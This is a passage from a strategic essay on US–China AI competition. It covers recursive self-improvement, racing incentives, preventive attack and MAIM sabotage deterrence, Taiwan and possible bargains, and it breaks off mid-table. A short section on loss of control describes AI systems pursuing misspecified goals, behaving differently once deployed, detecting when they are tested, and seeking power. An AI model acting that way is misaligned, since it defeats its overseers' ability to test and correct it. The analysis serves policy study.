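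Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026) reviews a study in which checking an AI system's changes accounted for 75–94% of the cost of self-improvement. Simpler methods could save about two-thirds of the tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for.

The review also describes a system in which models edit their own parameters, the numbers they learn in training. A model with 27 billion parameters improved by 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse. This is a reason not to start with a model that is too weak, but China's leading models are much larger, and the price of each round is likely to be a bigger problem for them.

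An early start also matters less if improvements do not yet lead to large further improvements. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is only twice the original gain. If each leads to another 90% as large, the total is ten times the original. A state whose weaker AI limits it to the twofold total could spend heavily for a modest result, while the leader gets the tenfold total from similar methods.

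Chinese companies might partly make up for this by releasing their models and publishing their methods, which lets them build on one another's gains. American companies can build on those gains too, so openness speeds up China's progress without necessarily narrowing the gap.

For a lagging state, the best early use of agents is work that saves compute and is easy to check automatically, such as making models run faster. The automatic checks will also be useful for stronger agents later. Automating research broadly makes more sense once the agents are good enough to make up for the experiments they displace.

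### Adoption, manufacturing and energy

A state might also give up on having the best AI and try to make better use of ordinary AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues from past industrial revolutions that using technology well matters most for a great power. His main example in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) is the United States between 1870 and 1914. It did not dominate the most important inventions in new industries such as electricity and chemicals, but it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of industry, and its economy outgrew Britain's and Germany's.

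Beijing's public plans fit this strategy. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called AI a "new engine" of economic growth. CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) links the speech to the government's "AI+" programme, which puts AI into factories, farms, transport, energy and medicine.

Ding doubts that China is good at adopting new technology. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to digital technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding also cites a government report that put China's shortage of AI workers at five million, and argues that censorship slows the release of AI products. Much of this evidence predates today's models, and a company may find it easier to adopt an AI agent than to retrain its staff for new software. Zhou ranks China well above the European Union in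 business use of AI, but that does not show that China is ahead of the United States.

Electricity is a more promising advantage. Zhou describes a widespread view in the industry that power has replaced chips as AI's main constraint. In April OpenAI paused a data-centre project in England, where industrial electricity costs about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection can take three to eight years. China is putting data centres in its energy-rich regions. If the leader had five times as many chips but could power only 70% of them, while the lagging state could power all of its own, the leader's advantage in working chips would fall to 3.5 to one. A state with plentiful electricity can also use domestic chips that need more power.

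Building industrial strength is the best hedge of the three strategies because it is valuable whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. If progress is slow, factories and power stations earn money. If progress is fast but models leak, the lagging state can use the copied AI in more factories than the leader has. Even if nothing leaks, the leader would need time to build its own physical industry.

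The historical argument is weakest in that last case. American manufacturers had decades to spread machine tools, whereas an intelligence explosion might pack decades of progress into months. The leader's AI could then plan its own adoption, find customers' problems and train their staff. A large industrial base would help the lagging state for a while, but the computers that run it would still be vulnerable to better hackers.

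### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Observers disagree about this partly because China's companies and its government may want different things. Several companies openly want AGI. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, with speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). The government talks mostly about growth. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* says Beijing sees AI as a normal technology, a cheap and useful export like many earlier ones.

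An essay in The Wire China, a business magazine, rejects the inference that this focus on deployment shows a lack of interest in AGI. That inference is weak because a government can want both AI in every factory and the most capable AI, and money from the first can pay for the second. Ding notes that China's national AI plan aims to make the country the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* supports this reading. It cites a common definition of AGI, average human performance across a wide range of abilities, and treats reaching that level as a matter of time. A company could get there without trying to start an intelligence explosion. But Zhipu also wants a model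 that trains itself, which suggests it is aiming beyond that level.

Some Chinese scholars doubt even AI's economic promise. Jiang Yuhao argues that huge spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry, especially in America, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A government that agreed with Jiang would see little reason to race.

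In November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article does not call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's view more than a change of policy. A government that fears an intelligence explosion may still race, because it may also fear being second.

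This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research, while the state supports AI mainly for other reasons and has not committed to a race for superintelligence. That could change quickly. The speaker in *Kimi and Xi* thinks the view of AI as a normal technology could prove badly wrong within three months, and expects Beijing to adapt if something frightens it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes two ways Beijing might respond. It could tighten licensing for models that are good at hacking, or give ministries and large companies first access to the strongest ones.

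Open release is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than it may seem, because a follower gives up little by releasing its models. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would not give its model away. If Beijing put most of China's chips into one laboratory and stopped publishing that laboratory's results, that would be much stronger evidence of a race.

### What racing costs

A lagging state that wants to catch up has less time for safety work, because each month of testing adds a month to its lag unless the leader waits too. The danger is greatest when AI begins to do the research. OpenAI's safety policy, as The Rundown AI describes it, classifies fully automated AI research as a "Critical" risk. One warning sign is a generation of progress taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Under the policy, OpenAI would stop further development at that point until it had defined adequate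 safeguards.

A leader is less likely to be overtaken during such a halt if its lead is large. If OpenAI were seven months ahead and stopped for four, a Chinese competitor that kept going would still be three months behind. If the competitor had already closed the gap to two months, it would overtake OpenAI halfway through the halt. A lagging state that catches up therefore reduces both the leader's margin for safety and its own.

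Racing to catch up also gives the leader a reason to hurry. Chow reports that leading American companies have made self-improvement a priority to widen their lead over Chinese ones. A weak programme may provoke this response as much as a strong one, because outsiders can read an ambitious paper more easily than they can inspect a laboratory. The five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans* could alarm an American official who did not know how few systems had shown lasting gains.

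Whether a lagging state should race depends on how bad its government thinks domination by the leader would be, compared with losing control of superintelligence. Suppose racing cuts the state's chance of falling under the leader's control from 40% to 30%, but raises the chance that someone loses control of superintelligence from 5% to 10%. Racing then makes sense only if the government considers loss of control less than twice as bad as domination. A government that dismissed the danger of losing control would race at these odds, but people who expect uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone would oppose it.

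Losing money is a less serious risk but a more likely one. If no intelligence explosion comes, a state that built huge clusters for automated research will own chips that go out of date within a few years. It could rent them to ordinary customers, but Jiang's argument implies that those customers might not gain enough to pay much. Power stations and factories keep their value longer. A fast follower has less to lose because it waits for others to prove what works.

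### The case for competing anyway

Supporters of competition can answer that every other form of protection depends on someone else. The leader can withdraw access to its models, break a promise or decide that an ally is no longer useful. Qing complains that certain countries have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls on AI, and from Beijing's perspective these controls are a good reason to make chips and models at home. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks the United States must keep its lead because it could not trust China with superintelligence.

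Competing can also make the other options work better. A state's own researchers and chips help it use a stolen model, and its own AI helps it recognise new threats sooner. The leader has more reason to bargain with a state that could soon catch up than with one that has stopped trying.

Restraint by the lagging state would not necessarily slow the leader down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies, so much of the pressure to hurry would remain if China stopped. This weakens the claim that a lagging state's programme is to blame for the leader's haste, though a close foreign rival still makes it harder for all the American companies to slow down together.

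These replies are persuasive reasons to stay close to the frontier but weaker reasons to race for full automation, because competing is least dependable when a lagging state has most to fear. With a fifth of the chips and nothing to copy, even a determined state could be 22 months behind after the leader's first year. A nuclear-armed state would then rely much more on its deterrent than on its AI.

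A lagging state could aim only for AI good enough to defend its networks, run its factories and understand what the leader is doing. The leader would struggle to tell this from an attempt to win the race, because both need much the same chips, researchers and data centres.

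## Preventive attack, sabotage and deterrence

A lagging state that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader instead. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller uses the term for anything from a missile strike on a data centre to hacking or covert sabotage. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker expects the other side to strike soon. International law may allow pre-emption, but it usually forbids preventive war.

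### Why expected decline tempts a state to act early

Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. But war is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

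Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and that the leader may soon become much stronger. The lagging state compares three outcomes:

- **War now.** It has a 40% chance of winning and fighting costs it 0.15, so war is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.
- **Peace with no shift in power.** A settlement that reflects each side's chances in a war gives it 0.4.
- **Peace followed by a shift in power.** Its chance of winning a later war falls to 10%, so the leader has no reason to leave it more than 0.1.

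Suppose the shift happens with probability p, and the leader would then leave the lagging state 0.1. Peace is worth 0.4 − 0.3p to the lagging state, which is less than the 0.25 it expects from attacking only if p is above 50%. It therefore attacks only if it thinks the shift is more likely than not.

Both sides would do better with a lasting deal than with war, even if the shift were certain. The leader could promise the lagging state 0.3 for good, which is more than the 0.25 the lagging state expects from war. The leader would keep 0.7, compared with 0.45 from a war in which it also lost 0.15 to the fighting. But once the leader was stronger, nothing would make it keep giving the lagging state more than 0.1. The lagging state can foresee this, so the promise does not stop it from attacking.

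Whether the lagging state attacks depends heavily on how much harm a war would do and how bad life would be after the shift. The table shows how likely the shift must be before the state attacks.

| Cost of war | If the shift leaves it 0.1 | If the shift leaves it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.35 | Never attacks | 88% |

A war between nuclear powers might well do damage of 0.35 or more. If the damage is 0.35, war is worth only 0.05, so a state that expects to keep 0.1 under peace won't attack, even if it is certain to decline. A government that expects to lose everything under peace might still attack, because 0.05 is more than nothing. If the damage were more than 0.4, even that government would keep the peace, unless it thought domination by the leader was worse than losing everything in dispute.

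Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explains why the speed of the shift matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites it as a standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other. The leader could try to prevent war by making concessions in advance, but it can make them only until power shifts. Suppose the stake yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war now is worth 2.5 to the lagging state (40% of the total, minus 1.5 in losses from fighting). If power shifts after three years, the leader can offer up to 3 in that time, which is more than enough. If it shifts after one year, the lagging state can get at most 1 in the first year and 0.1 in each of the other nine. That totals 1.9, which is less than war is worth, so no concession can prevent the war. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous in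 this respect because it might cause a large shift in power within months.

### What a lagging government would have to believe

A government would attack the leader's AI programme for this reason only if it believed that an intelligence explosion would ruin it, saw one coming and thought it could stop the explosion.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other countries' independence. If the rival thought each of these was 70% likely, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be 34%, well short of the 50% in the example. At 80% each, it would be 51%. Modest changes in a few intelligence assessments could therefore lead a government to attack when it otherwise would not.

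Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty makes an attack less likely. Uncertainty restrains a government that weighs the odds carefully, but a government that overestimates its rival may attack when no shift in the balance of power is coming. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to human-level AI, so faster and more open progress might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

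Amadori and colleagues, whose model introduced the "Vassal's Wager", expect an attack if AI progress is either highly predictable or highly visible to rivals. Lagging states would then reach a point where waiting would clearly weaken their position, and would probably try to disable the leader's programme by force, starting a very destructive war. If progress is neither predictable nor visible, they may not recognise that point when it comes. This forecast depends on the model's assumption that access to the best AI decides nearly everything, so a lagging state that waits loses completely. It is less convincing if a nuclear deterrent or a large industrial base would still protect the lagging state after an intelligence explosion.

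The attacker also needs a good chance of success. An attack on data centres need not be an all-out war, so the attacker's losses may be smaller. Suppose that the shift is certain unless the attack works, and that success restores the old balance. The attack then raises the lagging state's share from 0.1 to 0.4 with probability s, an expected gain of 0.3s. With a 50% chance of success, attacking makes sense only if the expected losses, including those from escalation, are below 0.15.

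*The Manhattan Trap* identifies three situations in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. The paper calls secrecy unlikely because the project would be so large. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting to copy their AI and make better use of it. China would then gain little from destroying research it hoped to steal. It may also doubt that the US government could control AI developed by a private company.

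These reasons for restraint could all weaken at once. If a leader automated its research, stopped selling its best models and pulled further ahead, its rivals would learn how much AI mattered just as they lost hope of copying the leader's models.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three ways a preventive war might start and judges the probability low. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent another state from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly knows what its AI can do, while a lagging state has to act on a forecast. The lagging state therefore has to worry about being attacked as well as about whether to attack, since its own AI programme could provoke the leader if it came close to catching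 up.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of the study, argues in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI that an attack is most likely if leaders believe human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. These are the beliefs of the dominance doctrine. Import AI warns that people who advise governments could make an attack more likely by teaching officials to take powerful AI seriously.

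The low estimate from RAND and the alarming one from Amadori and colleagues are partly compatible, because Amadori and colleagues describe what governments would do if they fully accepted that AI decides everything, and few governments act as if they do.

### Preventive attacks and restraint in the past

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows that a state may start a war it will probably lose. An American embargo had cut off most of Japan's oil, and American shipbuilding would soon make the US Navy far larger than Japan's. Several Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they thought waiting would be worse. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might think the same.

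The United States has twice declined to use force to stop a weaker rival from building nuclear weapons. It had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to keep the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening Moscow with war while the monopoly lasted. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. Moscow showed no interest, the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

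In both cases the shift in power turned out to be tolerable because the United States could still deter the new nuclear state. A lagging state can hope for the same outcome if its second-strike capability is safe. If it fears losing that capability, it has an incentive to act while its nuclear threats still work.

States have been much more willing to attack weaker countries. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither country could respond with nuclear weapons. These attacks show that governments will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but a lagging state that attacked the leader in AI would be taking on a stronger opponent, as Japan did.

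### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

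Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, since a victim that can no longer save itself can still retaliate, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial, in which a rival makes the leader's project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore does not require a state to survive a first strike, or the leader to know who sabotaged its project. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

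This would be one answer to the commitment problem, because a lagging state that can always stop the leader's project does not have to trust the leader's promises. This answer works only while the project stays vulnerable, so both sides have to keep it vulnerable.

The sabotage would start small and become more severe if the leader carried on. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an escalation ladder:

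1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centres
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Each step gives the leader a chance to stop before the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss these steps beforehand, tie each threat to a specific danger and let one another verify what their AI projects are doing. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals infer a bid for dominance. Their main example of a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage, is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without people.

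Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes further measures for those who favour MAIM. One is to build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Another is to forgo the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening and need not resort to bombing. Weaker security would also make the leader's model weights easier to steal. An unsigned reply to an earlier critique of MAIM counts such theft as sabotage too, because it narrows the gap.

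Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the claims before it are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

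Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. Delaney's figures sound much higher than Burdette and Demelash's "low" because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as open war, and expects the milder actions to be far more likely.

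Russia might be a more dangerous lagging state than China. It cannot compete in frontier AI, so it has less to lose from a general halt, and it has a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's best models.

### Red lines and detection

A red line works best if both sides can tell when someone has crossed it. Automated research arrives gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is sudden and unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls this a "salami slicing problem", because the leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For example, Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew during 2026, but no particular week stands out as the one in which a rival should have acted.

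David Abecassis makes a more detailed case in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence development. He thinks fully automated research is a poor red line because very little time may be left by then. Setting an earlier red line is also hard. Training a model to be better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at AI research too, so a ban on training models for AI research would have to cover much of the training for ordinary programming. Developers also cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

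Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold is unknown. Rivals could also clarify their limits through talks. If talks fail, an early act of sabotage would show the leader that it had gone too far.

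The power-grid example supports only part of this reply. A continent-wide blackout would cross the line wherever the line was drawn, so a vague threat is enough to prevent one. With automated research, no violation would be that obvious until a point when it may be too late to respond. A vague threat could still make the leader more cautious, but an American company could not tell from it whether next month's training run would cross the line.

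Detecting the project is a separate problem from defining the line. Outsiders can observe few of the useful signs of automated research, and Wildeford and Delaney expect that they will see even fewer if developers conceal their data centres or spread the work across many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. It would have to threaten other targets, such as assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

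Abecassis also worries that an intelligence explosion could be over before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. The earlier growth estimates fit their view better, since they put a tenfold acceleration more than a year away. However, a rival would not have all of that time, because it would have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and move up the escalation ladder while the leader's AI was getting better at defence.

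### Would sabotage stop the leader?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because the leader could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its work to another or spread training across many sites. Abecassis adds that if someone tampers with a model, its developer can return to the last good copy. An attack can also do far less physical damage than intended. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

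The earlier growth model can be used to estimate how much compute an attacker would have to disable. With λ = 0.5, the leader's research speed is proportional to the square root of its remaining compute. Losing 11% of its chips would make each stage of progress take only 6% longer, and losing half would make it take 41% longer. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would have to disable four-fifths of the leader's chips to slow it to the rival's own pace. If research depended mainly on experiments, losing half the chips would make each stage take twice as long.

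Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed the leaders are today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather put into research.

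Even a temporary setback to the leader might help a lagging state a lot. If sabotage delayed the leader by six months while the lagging state carried on, today's seven-month lag would shrink to one. Wildeford and Delaney, and Abecassis, judge sabotage mainly by whether it can halt a project, but a state that only wants to stay close needs much less. The leader would probably retaliate against the lagging state's own data centres. If both lost six months, the lag would return to seven months. If both lost their programmes altogether, the lagging state would gain, because the gap would be gone. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. A threat to respond in kind may therefore not deter the lagging state.

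Abecassis has seen something similar in exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged and slowed each other, but spying, hacking and bombing never stopped AI development. These were only a few games, and their results depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

### Would the threat change the leader's plans?

Even effective sabotage may fail as a deterrent. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a leader that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. If so, the leader might as well continue. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the leader, stopping or being sabotaged is worth nothing, and sabotage would work 90% of the time. Continuing is then worth 10 on average, minus whatever the leader must give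 up to continue. The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if what it must give up is worth more than 10.

A serious attempt could lead to greater losses than this if it put the company's commercial data centres at risk, or if the rival was ready to attack targets outside AI. But such a threat relies on punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely than denial to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

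Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the leader refuses to stop. The threat would push the leader towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it still carried on, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it is also a large concession, because a leader that has only slowed down can still win.

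The lagging state might also be unwilling to risk an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, the threat should deter China from sabotaging American AI as well as from attacking the power grid.

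An attack would also break current norms, because training AI is a normal business activity and bombing a data centre in another country would be an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. A leader would be unlikely to accept that description of its own companies, especially if their data centres also served hospitals and banks.

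Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive answer is that many of these problems would exist without MAIM. A state that fears superintelligence will be tempted to attack with or without a system of deterrence, and poor information could lead it to attack by mistake in either case. If so, talks about red lines and an agreed escalation ladder are worth having. The argument gives weaker support to the advice to leave AI projects vulnerable, because the leader would be giving up protection against all thieves and saboteurs.

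Critics have proposed several alternatives. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute. Rivals could see a chip factory or a giant data centre long before they could detect an intelligence explosion, but limits on either would also delay AI's benefits. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI companies and their suppliers resilient enough that attacking them would achieve little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides.

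Resilience lowers an attacker's chance of success, so in the worked example it makes an attack less attractive. But protection takes years to build, and a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to strike before it was finished. The leader would be safer if it started building early, while its rivals still thought they could catch up.

### Taiwan

The rivalry over AI overlaps with a much older dispute over Taiwan. China claims the self-governing island, and the United States might fight to defend it. Taiwan's TSMC also makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a war there would affect every country's compute.

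China might attack Taiwan earlier if it expected American AI to ruin its chances of taking the island later. Suppose it thought it had a 40% chance of success now and only a 10% chance once the United States had much better AI. The United States could promise not to use its new strength to settle Taiwan's status, but China would have no way to enforce that promise, so the commitment problem arises again. China's armed forces are also already prepared to attack Taiwan, which is a more familiar target than a data centre in Texas.

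Fearon also considers what would happen if China got human-level AI first and used better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces. Fearon thinks the United States could protect its own missiles by moving and hiding them, much as nuclear powers protect theirs, but it would need time to prepare.

Chips add another motive, because American export controls already keep many of the best ones from China, so an interruption of Taiwan's exports would hurt the leader's AI programme more than China's. But the effect would be slow, because chips already in data centres would keep running. If the leader's stock of chips would otherwise have doubled in a year, a year without new ones would leave it with half of what it had planned. With λ = 0.5, its research would then go about 70% as fast as it would have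 with the extra chips. An intelligence explosion that took only a few months would hardly slow down.

To use the chip supply against the leader, China would therefore have to act well before an intelligence explosion, when it would have the least evidence that one was coming. It would also lose the Taiwanese chips that its own electronics industry buys. Capturing the factories would help little, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise, and might not survive the fighting. Chips alone are a weak reason for China to start a war, though they could matter to a government already close to starting one.

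If the United States made more advanced chips at home, China would have less to gain from cutting off Taiwan's exports, but the United States would also have less reason to defend the island. If Beijing gave more weight to the second effect, it might see an invasion as less risky.

A war over Taiwan could also spread to the two sides' AI industries, even if neither government started it over AI. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting. Such strikes are more plausible during a war than in peacetime, because the attacker would already have accepted many of the losses and risks of war.

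## Agreements and promises of restraint

A lasting deal would leave both the leader and the lagging state better off than a war would, so negotiation is the obvious alternative to a preventive attack. The lagging state can ask the leader to slow down, accept limits, share its gains or promise not to abuse its strength. The leader has reasons to agree, including the risk of losing control of the AI it builds. The main difficulty is keeping the deal in force once the leader no longer needs it.

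### Four possible bargains

| Bargain | What the lagging state gains | Why the leader might agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown of automated research | Time to adapt and prepare defences | Time for safety work | Outsiders can hardly see how much research AI does |
| Limit on capability | A fixed level it can catch up to | No rival will build more dangerous AI | Developers can't fully predict what a new model can do |
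| Shared access or benefits | Better AI, chips or income | Others have less reason to steal or attack | The leader can withdraw whatever it has not yet handed over |
| Promise not to exploit superiority | Its independence | The promise costs little if the leader never meant to attack | Nothing may enforce it later |

A slowdown, a freeze and a ceiling on AI capability would affect the lagging state differently. Suppose it is seven months behind. If both sides halve their pace, the capability gap stays the same and the lagging state needs 14 months to reach the leader's present level. If both freeze development, it never reaches that level. If they agree on a ceiling at the leader's present level, the lagging state reaches it in seven months, and the leader then keeps only the advantage of having more chips. The lagging state should therefore prefer a ceiling, while a leader that wants to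 stay ahead should prefer a freeze.

Shared benefits are worth most to the lagging state if the leader cannot take them back, so chips are better than access to a model. Benefits can also make the leader's progress less frightening. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States emphasise uses that would also benefit its adversaries, such as eradicating diseases.

### Losing control as a shared danger

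The leader might build a superintelligence that it cannot control. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Designers might specify a goal badly, and the AI might follow what they wrote instead of what they meant. Training might also reward the right behaviour without showing why the AI behaves that way, so it could act differently once deployed. Tests may not reveal the problem, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. Even without hostility, the AI could do great harm just by taking resources that people need.

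Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. AI can seek power without being superintelligent or succeeding in taking it.

*The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, but argues that anyone who wants to race should worry about it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and a system that could do that could also defeat the forces of the state that built it. Loss of control is also most likely during the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage would require. Even if the leader kept control, the few people who ran the AI might gain enough power at home to end liberal democracy.

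The paper concludes that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, a race between them 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if racing alone carries a 20% chance of losing control, an outcome worth −5, its average value falls to 3, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival will probably do the same.

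With these values, a government that puts the risk below 10% would still face a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade officials who regard loss of control as science fiction.

Governments that disagree about the size of the risk can still share safety research, because no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no inspections, because each side has its own reasons to use what it learns.

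Better methods for controlling AI would not protect the lagging state from the leader, because making AI more obedient also makes it a more dependable weapon. If researchers solved the control problem completely, the leader would lose one of its main reasons for restraint.

### Why a deal is worth most early

The lagging state's bargaining power depends on what it can do without a deal, and automated research could weaken most of its alternatives. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, the leader has to offer the lagging state at least 0.25 to keep the peace before power shifts, but needs to offer no more than 0.1 afterwards.

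The leader also has less need for the lagging state to agree to a pause as its own lead grows. With a seven-month lead, it can pause alone for six months without being overtaken, and needs an agreement only for a longer pause. With a 22-month lead, it could pause alone for more than a year and a half.

Before AI research is fully automated, the leader can't be sure of staying ahead, so a rule that restrains whoever wins would protect either side if it lost. If American officials thought China had a 30% chance of overtaking them, they might accept limits on the winner that they would reject at 3%.

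Unfortunately, governments also have the least evidence of danger at this stage, and may not want to give up much to avoid it. They could agree on the terms now and let them take effect later, for example when AI leads half of the research at any major developer. Both sides would then have to trust the measurement that triggered the limits, and impose the limits quickly because progress might already be speeding up.

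### Promises from a much stronger state

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines what happens if the leader gains a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and ask how the United States could credibly promise not to do it. The same reasoning would apply to China if it led.

Promises of restraint face two problems. The power-shift problem is that penalties that restrain a state today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. Foreign governments may no longer be able to punish it, and a fine that seems enormous now may be trivial after years of explosive growth. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. If each of three successive governments had a 90% chance of honouring a promise, the promise would have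 only a 73% chance of surviving all three.

A leader's words alone are weak evidence of its intentions, because an aggressive leader would say the same things as a peaceful one. A costly signal is an action whose cost either reveals the leader's intentions or changes its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four types of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive leader? |
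|---|---|---|---|
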